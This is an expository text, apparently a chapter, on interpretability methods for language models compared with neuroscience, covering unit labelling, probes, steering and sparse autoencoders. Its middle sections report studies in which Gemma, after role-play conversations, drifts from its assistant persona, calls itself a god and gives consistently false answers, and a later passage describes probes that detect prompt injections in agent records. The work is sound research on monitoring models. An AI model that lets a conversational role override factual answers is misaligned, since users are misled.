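Drug experiments are harder to interpret because drugs usually affect more than one process. A drug that blocks inhibition also makes many neurons fire more, which can cause adaptation elsewhere in the circuit. Baccus and Meister avoided this problem by injecting current into a single ganglion cell without disturbing the cells that supply its input.

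## Labelling language-model units on different text collections

When a neuron's filter differs between stimulus sets, physiologists need special tests to find out whether the neuron has changed. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so a unit computes the same function of its input whichever texts a researcher runs through the model. But the role the researcher assigns to the unit can depend heavily on those texts.

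To label a unit, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model, find the inputs that activate the unit most, and name what those inputs share. If the top ten passages all mention coffee, they label it a coffee unit. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features per layer, so a second language model often writes the labels. Researchers can also study a unit's weights directly.

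The text collection corresponds to the stimulus set, and the label corresponds to the filter. But the label is usually based on a narrower sample. A spike-triggered average uses every stimulus that came before a spike, while a label based on the ten passages that activate the unit most strongly is more like a receptive field mapped from a cell's ten largest bursts.

### Three labels for one neuron

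In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that labelling a unit from a single text collection can be misleading. They gave 624,712 sentences to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

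For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had only one of these collections would have chosen a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

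To find out how common such patterns are, pairs of annotators looked for them in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
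|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the 2021 paper gives no confidence intervals. A rough 95% interval is 61% to 91% for the neurons and 5% to 31% for the random sentences, so top sentences share more than random ones. But random directions did as well as neurons, and there is no reason to think the model uses a random direction for anything in particular. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a specific role.

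### Why the top sentences share a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes for a unit's label changing between text collections, one of which is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only the 768 numbers BERT produces for it. Suppose a unit's activation is a + b, where a is high for questions about songs and b is high for sentences that begin with a date. If a collection of questions contains no sentences that begin with a date, b stays at zero and the ten sentences that activate the unit most are all about songs. In an encyclopedia, the top ten might all begin with dates. Each label describes only one term of a fixed rule, much as sparse noise can reveal only one subregion of a V1 cell's receptive field.

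This explains why the patterns differ between collections, but not why random directions have patterns at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute those patterns to BERT's tendency to represent similar sentences with similar numbers, which gives the sentences similar activations along any direction. If one sentence about census figures ranks near the top, others like it probably will too, and they can fill most of the top ten even if the direction has nothing to do with censuses.

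They tested this by comparing the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the whole collection. As predicted, the average overlap between the two sets was higher for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for those without (0.010), and the difference was statistically significant. However, both values are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so most top sentences are farther from each other than from their nearest neighbours. The test supports local similarity as a cause of the patterns but does not show that it explains most of them.

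A few unusual sentences also appear in the top tens of many neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences did not eliminate the misleading patterns, so these outliers are not their main cause.

The third cause is variation between annotators. One reported 1.6 patterns per direction examined and another reported 0.56, so some of the patterns probably reflect the annotator.

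The paper also distinguishes three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes steadily more common along some direction, whatever kind of text one starts from. A dataset-level concept does so only among sentences like those in one collection. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which it becomes more common. A label that doesn't name a collection is justified only for a global concept.

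Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts by sorting each collection's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counting how often a given word occurred in each group. If the groups were in random order, the count would rise or fall steadily across all five 1.7% of the time. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs had a steady trend, and 1.9% had one in all four collections. That 1.9% is far more than chance would produce across four collections, so some global directions exist. But fewer than a tenth of the trends in one collection appeared in all four. The true share may be somewhat higher, because random variation in any one of the twenty groups can break a steady trend.

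With each collection, the researchers sampled a different part of the same fixed function. This is not adaptation, because BERT processed each sentence separately, so no sentence could affect the response to the next. A test sentence would give exactly the same activation after a million Quora questions as after a million lines from novels. A token's activation can change with the text before it in the same input, but that text is part of the stimulus.

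Many researchers now label features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Training makes each feature active on few inputs, which should make it easier to describe in a phrase. But a biased sample of texts can still produce a misleading label, as it can for a neuron. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several text collections, including examples from the full range of activations, testing the same tokens with and without their context, and checking how well the label predicts activations on held-out text.

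### Comparing collections

Text collections, like stimulus sets, are most informative when they differ in only one respect. Serbian allows such a comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and converting one script to the other changes no words and no meaning. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Karne tested features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose published labels described a meaning.

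At layer 53 of 62, these features were inactive for 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The labels, such as "political leaders", did not indicate these differences. The gap between English and Serbian arises partly because the features were chosen for working in English and Russian. The gap between the scripts is harder to explain this way, since Russian also uses Cyrillic and the selection should, if anything, have favoured it. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that were most common in training. Another feature with a similar meaning might have been active instead, but the test would not detect it.

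The collection can also determine which features get a label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ranked features by how much more active they were on worked-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. They made one ranking with solutions to maths problems and another with answers to general questions. In six layers of two Gemma models, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features.

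If two text collections give different labels for a unit, it is best to compare the raw activations before choosing between them. In BERT, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for only 38% of collection pairs. The top sentences in one collection may therefore activate a unit weakly compared with those in another, and the pattern they share may be poor evidence of what the unit responds to. If both sets of activations are strong, the label has to cover both patterns or name the collection it applies to.

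Labelling some random directions in the same way also helps. If their patterns are as clear as the unit's, the patterns probably come from the text collection. An untrained model is another useful control. *Position* (2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations even for networks with random weights.

### Looking below the top activations

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens. Half are about coffee, with an activation of 10, and half are about coffins, with an activation of 4. The top 20 examples would all be about coffee. A sample drawn evenly from each part of the activation range, including zero, would also include the coffin examples. A label based only on the top examples can fail to fit the weaker ones, or can also fit passages where the feature is inactive.

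The share of tokens that activate a feature can alone show that its label is bad. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One feature with a label about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, a 2026 study of image features, a language model predicted which images would activate a feature more. Its predictions were substantially better when it had seen weakly activating images as well as the most strongly activating ones. But the weak examples were not enough to distinguish properties that usually occur together. One feature seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, but it might have responded to the pose of the tail or to birds in flight. Distinguishing these possibilities requires images in which one property changes and the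 others do not.

### The same token with and without its context

With text, changing one property at a time is fairly easy. Ronge and colleagues tested several features with coffee in their labels on single words and short phrases:

| Label | What activated the feature |
|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | "Coffee", even among nonsense words |
| Topics related to coffee, including its origins | Words near a mention of coffee, such as "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa" |
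| References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| References to coffee | The letters "coff", including those in "coffin" |

The labels suggest similar features, but the features need very different amounts of surrounding text. If a word alone activates a feature as strongly as the word in context does, the feature mostly detects the word. If the word alone doesn't activate the feature, researchers can next test other words in the same context. Here "poison" activated the feature as well as "coffee" did after "cup of", so the label should describe the phrase rather than the drink. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the results show that such mismatches occur but not how often.

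Ma and colleagues give a better estimate of how often supposed reasoning features respond mainly to a few tokens. They examined the 100 top-ranked features in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning text. In 30% to 78% of these features, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the total activation. That alone doesn't make the reasoning label wrong, because real reasoning often contains words like "therefore".

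Ma and colleagues therefore took a few of the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activate each feature and inserted them into 64-token passages of ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, and for 23% to 66% the effect was large (at least 0.8 standard deviations). These figures are probably somewhat high, because they tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the strongest result for each feature.

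A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. One feature was active on reasoning that set out what one "first" needs to do, but also on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple. It was inactive when the model paraphrased the reasoning without that construction. None of the 248 features passed. The test is strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few failures, and a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also fail. The results are good evidence against labelling any one of these features "reasoning", but several together might still represent it.

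The same kind of test can find inputs missing from a collection. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in a Gemma model's vocabulary directly after the marker that opens a text. For one feature, most of the available examples from a large collection showed the word "the". Probing found 22 tokens that activated the feature but appeared in none of those examples, including the Italian "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the". A label based on such Italian words then correctly separated all the test texts.

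Another feature did not respond to any single token, so a scan of isolated tokens would have made it look inactive. When Liu and colleagues put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". Probing can find such features only if someone guesses a useful context, so it works best alongside a text collection. Labels that started from probing scored 88.5% after revision, compared with 91.4% for labels that started from collection examples. The score combines how often the feature activates on texts that fit the label with how often it stays inactive on similar texts just outside the label.

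### Predicting held-out activations

The final check is to use the written label to predict the unit's activation on new texts. The choice of score matters, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with an invented neuron that responds to pets. The test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron | Images that do both, as a share of images that do either |
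|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score if we look only at activating images, as people do when they check a label against the top examples, and "dog" gets one if we look only at images that fit the label. Only the last column identifies "pet" as the best label. Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, five reliably penalized labels that were too broad or too narrow. Correlation between predicted and actual activations did best, as long as the test texts were a fair sample.

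A common shortcut is to test a label on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the feature most, but this fails to detect overly broad labels for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label fits those passages and an equal number of others. Among 100 random inactive passages, probably none fit the label, so the label gets a nearly perfect score even though half of the passages it describes do not activate the feature. To detect the error, the test needs passages chosen because they fit or nearly fit the label, whether or not they activate the feature.

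One way to test a label is to write new passages that match it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was about web development instructions. Passages written to match this label did not activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. But passages written from a label can't reveal that the label is too narrow, since they leave out the other things that activate the feature. Finding those still requires a fair sample of ordinary text.

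The score also depends on which models write and test the label. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model wrote labels and another used them to tell activating passages from random inactive ones. For important features in one small model, the average score rose from 0.551 to 0.669 when the labelling and testing models swapped roles, where guessing would score 0.5. A low score may therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the testing model applied it badly. Two features' scores are comparable only if the same models wrote and tested both labels.

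Finally, at least some of the held-out text should come from a collection that was not used to write the label. The song label for neuron 221 could predict activations on new Quora questions quite well, because they have the same gaps as the old ones. Testing the label on Wikipedia would show whether sentences unrelated to songs activate the neuron as strongly as the Quora questions did. In the earlier two-input example, new data from the same stimulus set also did not expose the biased filter.

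## Tracking language-model features as the context grows

A label that describes a unit accurately early in a text can become inaccurate later in the same text. A token's activations depend on its context, the text before it, so a direction that separates true answers from false ones in a short exchange might not do so after a long conversation. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. They fit the probe on short inputs, then apply it, with its weights fixed, at successively later turns.

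A change in the probe's output doesn't prove that the direction's meaning has changed. *Meandering on Manifolds*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each sentence in short stories. As the mood of a story changed, the activations moved along a path through a map of emotions, as they should if the model is following the plot. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activations along a fixed direction related to a model's persona, in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The activations drifted away from the usual assistant persona most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed close to it in conversations about coding. The direction could have kept the same meaning while the persona changed.

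A stricter test uses inputs whose correct classification can't depend on the conversation, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

### The margin score

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran this test on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions for which "yes" was the true answer half the time, so a probe could not succeed just by telling "yes" from "no". They gave the model each question with the true answer and again with the false one, and recorded the activations x at the answer token. The probe therefore scored both answers, whichever one the model would have chosen. Its score is

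φ = w·x + b

where regularized logistic regression sets the weights w and the offset b. Their summary measure is the margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

The margin is the true answer's score minus the false answer's, summed over all questions in a set. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe ranks the false answer above the true one.

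The subtraction cancels the offset b and any other shift that affects both answers equally. If a conversation lowered every score by 4, the true answer would score −1 and the false one −6. A threshold at zero would classify both as false, but the margin would still be 5. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found such a shift when it applied a truth probe fitted on plain text to text in a chat format. The format changed the offset but not the direction, so the paper reports gaps between scores instead of absolute values.

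The margin can also mislead when a few questions with large differences outweigh the rest. If nine questions add 1 each and a tenth adds −12, the margin is −3, although the probe ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly.

### A factuality direction that reverses

In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. A probe fitted without any preceding conversation then ranked false answers above true ones, and a similar probe for ethics also reversed. These probes might have been tracking the answer the model should give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, to find a direction that tracks the facts with or without the opposite-day instruction.

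They applied this more robust probe to two conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. For general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative in both conversations.

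The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite-day prompt | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

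Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0% means the model consistently gave the wrong answer. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the machine consciousness result, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness. The identity questions were supposed to be independent of context, but accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model called itself a god. It can be hard to predict which questions a conversation will affect.

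The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe could reliably read factuality, and persisted in the later layers. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a truth direction without labelled answers. This method was less stable than the labelled probe, and after a conversation it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

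### Role and content

The reversal can occur without Gemma generating the claims itself. In both conversations, the researchers inserted existing text as Gemma's side. When they reran the consciousness conversation live, with Gemma writing its own replies and the user's messages kept as close to the original as possible, the margins changed in much the same way.

In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The factuality scores swung as Gemma took each side in turn. Scores could also recover after a long conversation in one direction. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticizes its earlier answers, the margin for chakras questions moved most of the way back towards the correct side without becoming positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of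 those questions correctly.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. The scores hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model becoming conscious.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's activations change to fit the role it is playing, and that a lasting change in "belief" is less likely. The rapid swings during the argument support this. The stories are weaker evidence because they differ from the conversations in content as well as framing. A closer comparison would put the same claims in a story and in the model's own messages.

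The effect was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Larger models may take on roles more readily, or the small model may make less use of a long context. The only other model family tested was Qwen3, whose 14-billion-parameter model reproduced the opposite-day reversal. But it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so it gave no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

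The study covers few conversations and few concepts. The probe reads activations after the answer has appeared, so the experiment can't show whether the reversed scores cause the wrong answers. Asking the question might itself change the role the model is playing.

### What the probe might be reading

The information about which answer is true could survive in the activations even when a probe reverses. Suppose the activations contain two signals. The first, t, is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second, p, is positive for the answer that suits the current role. A probe computes t + 0.5p:

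| Context | t for the true answer | p for the true answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Opposite day | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Long role-play | 1 | −3 | −0.5 |

False answers have the opposite scores. The probe classifies answers correctly in both training contexts, but its scores reverse in the third, although t has not changed. Including opposite-day examples in the training data reduces the probe's weight on p, but may not remove it if the role signal is stronger in one training context than in the other.

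Several papers have found confusions of this kind. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined probes fitted in a context where the true answer was always the prescribed one, so the training data could not separate the two. These probes tracked the true answer at middle layers and reversed only at later ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements of fact were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. A "not" in such statements was enough, without any conversation, to reverse the probes from layers 4 to 10, which then ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

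These results don't fully explain the reversal in Gemma, which was present at every layer where the probe could read factuality. The probe may also partly track how likely a statement is in its context, a concern that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* raises about its own truth probes. After many claims about chakras, another is likely, but nothing in the conversation is about sound in a vacuum. A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore reverse only for the chakras questions.

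Better training can make a probe more robust to role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested an earlier truth probe on personas that contradict the facts, and the probe scored 0.628, close to chance. Reading the activations at the end of the model's turn and putting the training statements in a chat format both improved the result. The best version was also trained on questions that force the model to give the opposite of the true answer.

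Lampinen and colleagues also included reversed answers, but they read the activations at the "yes" or "no" token. Running the newer probe on the chakras conversation would help show whether the truth is missing from the activations or just hard to read at that token.

### Steering at later turns

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. The factuality probe uses activations from after the answer has appeared, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate probe for steering. It uses activations at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer should be "yes". Adding this probe's direction made the model answer "yes" more often when there was no preceding conversation, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, steering had roughly the same effect as with no preceding conversation.

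The reversal shows that steering that works on short inputs may not have the same effect later in a longer context. It provides little evidence about the reversed factuality scores, because the two probes read different tokens.

Some steering methods hold up well over many turns. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts. It chose the settings based on the first reply, then asked 19 follow-up questions. The share of replies that were fluent and about the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's method, from 52% to 37% with the best of the other activation-steering methods, and from 91% to 71% with a written instruction in the system prompt. The follow-up questions never named a subject and relied on the earlier replies, so the conversation helped keep the model on the concept. A conversation that pushes the model into a different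 role would be a harder test.

### New structure from an in-context graph

Context can also give familiar words relationships that they did not have in the training data. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list by repeatedly stepping from one word to a neighbouring one, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list but not the grid.

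At each stage they averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In a similar experiment with fruit and vegetables on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in a later layer, as they were on the ring.

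To measure this, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words form a ring in the order A, B, C, D. If their activations lie at the corners of a unit square in the same order, the energy is 4, counting each link once. If the order around the square is A, C, B, D, two of the four links are diagonals and the energy is 6. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

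Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, and larger grids needed more context before the fast phase began. This did not match two predictions for a model that only recalls which words have appeared next to each other. If one appearance of a word is enough to recall its neighbours, accuracy after l tokens on a graph of n words should be about 1 − (1 − 1/n)^l, which is 87% after 100 tokens with 50 words. The second prediction was similar but required two appearances.

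A simple process could still produce some of the geometry. If the activation at each word keeps a trace of the previous word, averaging over the list mixes each word with its neighbours and brings them closer together. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed sequences from two graphs to test whether the model does more than copy local transitions. At intermediate mixtures, the activations contained both graphs at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. Inserting activations from one run into late layers of another almost fully transferred the first run's graph preference. The researchers conclude that the model probably infers the overall structure and copies local transitions in parallel.

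The new structure can form alongside the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two strongest directions still showed the normal order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. So, unlike the factuality probe in the chakras conversation, a probe for the normal order could keep working while other directions acquired a new use. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models formed such layouts but had difficulty using them for a later task.

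### Non-stationary activations and sparse autoencoders

A signal is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that language-model activations are not stationary. In two models given ordinary text, the number of independent ways activations varied across texts grew steadily with position. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart also depended on their position in the text. Both measures were nearly constant in an artificial stationary signal built for comparison.

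Lubana and colleagues also found that the best-fitting weighted sum of the preceding 500 tokens' activations could explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. Some of this fit comes from having so many activations to combine. In a model with 2,304-dimensional activations, such as Gemma-2-2B, 500 random directions would explain about 22% of the variance of data spread evenly in all directions, and more if the variance is concentrated in a few directions.

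The 80% figure shows strong dependence on context, which doesn't imply non-stationarity. In a stationary signal where each value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the past also explains 81% of the variance. Non-stationarity doesn't imply that directions change their meaning, either. A feature for the end of an argument could be more active late in a text and still mean the same thing throughout.

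These findings conflict with an assumption behind ordinary sparse autoencoders. Training minimizes

Σ_t [ ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λ R(z_t) ]

where x_t is the activation at token t, D is the dictionary, z_t lists how active each feature is, and R is a penalty for using many features. Minimizing this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable features under the prior

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λ R(z_t))

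The prior is a product of identical factors, one for each token, so it treats the features at different tokens as independent draws from one distribution. A feature active on ten consecutive tokens is as likely under this prior as one active on ten tokens scattered through a book. The prior also assumes about the same number of active features at the start of a text as at the end. Lubana and colleagues prove that if this number is too small for the local structure of the activations, the autoencoder must describe some neighbouring activations with different sets of features.

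The prior doesn't force the resulting features to be independent. Each x_t contains information from the context, so a feature can stay active through a paragraph even though the autoencoder processes one token at a time. Lampinen and colleagues warn that such features might also change meaning during a conversation, but they tested only probes, not features from sparse autoencoders.

### Predictable and novel parts

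Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation in two:

x_t = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer produces the predictable part of the activation by forming a weighted combination of information from earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then describes the remaining, novel part, which is the only part that has to be sparse and independent over time. "Predictable" is slightly misleading, because the method uses the current activation to choose the weights on the earlier ones. The predictable part is therefore what the past can account for, which is easier to find than a forecast.

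The researchers trained the method on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. They separated the activations into slow and fast components and compared each with the features, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, and the novel part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary sparse autoencoders captured some slow structure but matched the fast component more closely, scoring 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one.

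In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was much more similar for tokens from the same event than for those from different events. It also separated the user's messages from the assistant's in chats. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, it grouped the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary features followed the misleading one. On one of Park and colleagues' graphs, it showed the layout more clearly than ordinary features. Replacing a word's predictable part with another word's changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of nine words, and no other kind of code allowed this.

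The method has practical problems. With Llama, the novel part often dominated during training until Lubana and colleagues changed how it selected features, and in a deeper layer the predictable part never became dominant. They suggest that deep layers discard context the model no longer needs to predict the next token. If so, ordinary sparse autoencoders may suit those layers.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) also reports that Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations less well than standard autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B it explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for a standard autoencoder, and it needed about a billion more parameters. Lubana and colleagues had reported equal performance, but they trained on about twice as many tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

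### Features with different time scales

Luo and colleagues also measured how much ordinary features carry forward from one token to the next. They left a trained autoencoder unchanged and added a correction to its reconstruction:

corrected reconstruction = ordinary reconstruction + Σ_j w_j f_j(t − 1) d_j

Here f_j(t − 1) is the activation of feature j at the previous token, d_j is its direction and w_j is a fitted weight. A positive weight means that a feature's activation at the previous token helps predict more of its direction at the current token. Across two models and two kinds of autoencoder, 76% to 91% of features had positive weights, compared with the roughly half expected if the weights were only noise.

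The effect is widespread but small. The average weight was 0.07 to 0.09, and the correction removed only 0.4% to 0.9% of the reconstruction error. When the past activations came from unrelated sentences, the average weight was close to zero and the reconstruction did not improve.

Because features differed in how much they carried forward, Luo and colleagues built an autoencoder that learns a time scale for each one. Feature j has a state h_j, which combines its previous state with its new activation a_j:

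h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

A feature with λ_j = 0.1 keeps 10% of its state from one token to the next and almost nothing after three. With λ_j = 0.9, it keeps 35% after ten tokens. Most features had a small learned λ_j and responded to local patterns such as "U.S. Pat. No.", while the slowest 1% responded to broader topics such as cosmology. Larger models tended to have slower features, with the median λ_j rising from 0.125 in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 0.338 in one with 12 billion.

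Luo and colleagues then fitted probes at one point in a text and applied them at later points without refitting. The texts were records of an AI agent's work, and some contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material such as an email. The probes used features from Gemma-2-2B to detect the injection. At the end of the injected text, probes on ordinary autoencoder features were 94% to 97% accurate. Over the next 350 tokens their accuracy fell towards chance, while a probe on the slow features remained informative.

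The slow features probably stay active because later text keeps reactivating them, not just because they store the original signal. The slowest example listed for Gemma has a λ_j of 0.918, so its state falls to 1% of its original value in about 54 tokens. Storage alone could keep the slow features active only if a few of them were much slower than this.

The injection signal for ordinary features faded with distance, whereas the factuality signal in the chakras conversation changed sign. Averaging over recent tokens can help recover a weak signal, but it does not correct a reversed sign.

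## How far the comparison between neurons and language models holds

A probe that stops working late in a conversation resembles a filter that predicts badly on a new stimulus set. The table compares the two cases. Its pairings are inferences from the experiments described so far, not an established scheme.

| | Recorded neuron | Unit in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input set | Stimulus set, such as noise or films | Text collection, or the context before a token |
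| Memory | Voltages, ion channels and synapses, mostly hidden from the experimenter | The earlier tokens in the context |
| What changes | Gain, threshold, filter shape and possibly connections | Activations, while the weights stay fixed |
| Time scale | Less than 0.2 seconds to many minutes | Counted in tokens, and a new context resets it at once |
| Pool for normalization | Other neurons, with unequal and mostly unknown weights | All entries of one token's activation, with equal weights |
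| Available tests | Common test stimuli, switches between sets, prediction across sets, injected current, drugs | Common test inputs, switches, prediction across sets, exact replay, edited contexts, direct reading of weights |

The stimulus set determines which inputs the experimenter samples, and it can also change the neuron's state. In a language model these two effects are separate. The choice of texts affects only the sample, and the model's response to a given token can change only with the context within the same text.

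*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares mixed selectivity, the neuroscientists' term for a neuron responding to several different properties, with polysemanticity, the equivalent term for networks. Interpretability researchers mostly see polysemanticity as an obstacle, while neuroscientists have looked for benefits of mixed selectivity, such as flexibility. Researchers have also compared normalization in brains and networks, where the formulas can be set side by side.

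### Normalization layers

In most language models, each token has a running activation called the residual stream. Attention layers add information from other tokens to it, and feedforward layers add the results of processing that token alone. Before each of these layers reads the stream, a normalization layer rescales a copy of it. The two common types are

LayerNorm: y_i = γ_i (x_i − μ) / √(v + ε) + β_i

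RMSNorm: y_i = γ_i x_i / √(m + ε)

Here x_i is one entry of the token's activation, μ and v are the mean and variance of all its entries, and m is the mean of their squares. The weights γ_i and β_i are fixed after training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a token's activation is (2, 0, 0, 0), and every γ_i is 1. The mean square is 4/4 = 1, so the root mean square is 1 and RMSNorm leaves the first entry at 2. Now suppose the token has some context before it, and attention adds 4 to the second and third entries. The activation is then (2, 4, 4, 0), the root mean square is √(36/4) = 3, and the first entry becomes 0.67. The gain on this entry has fallen from 1 to 1/3, although its input is still 2.

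With LayerNorm, the first entry would go from 1.73 to −0.30, changing sign because the mean has risen above the entry's value before normalisation. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that researchers can build mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Division is then the only nonlinear step, and the two types of layer are equivalent.

*Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives one formula that covers both layer normalization and divisive normalization. Layer normalization pools over the whole layer and sets the constant in the divisor to zero, while divisive normalization pools over a neighbourhood of units and can use a larger constant. Adding such a constant to layer normalization improved the performance of the paper's image and language networks.

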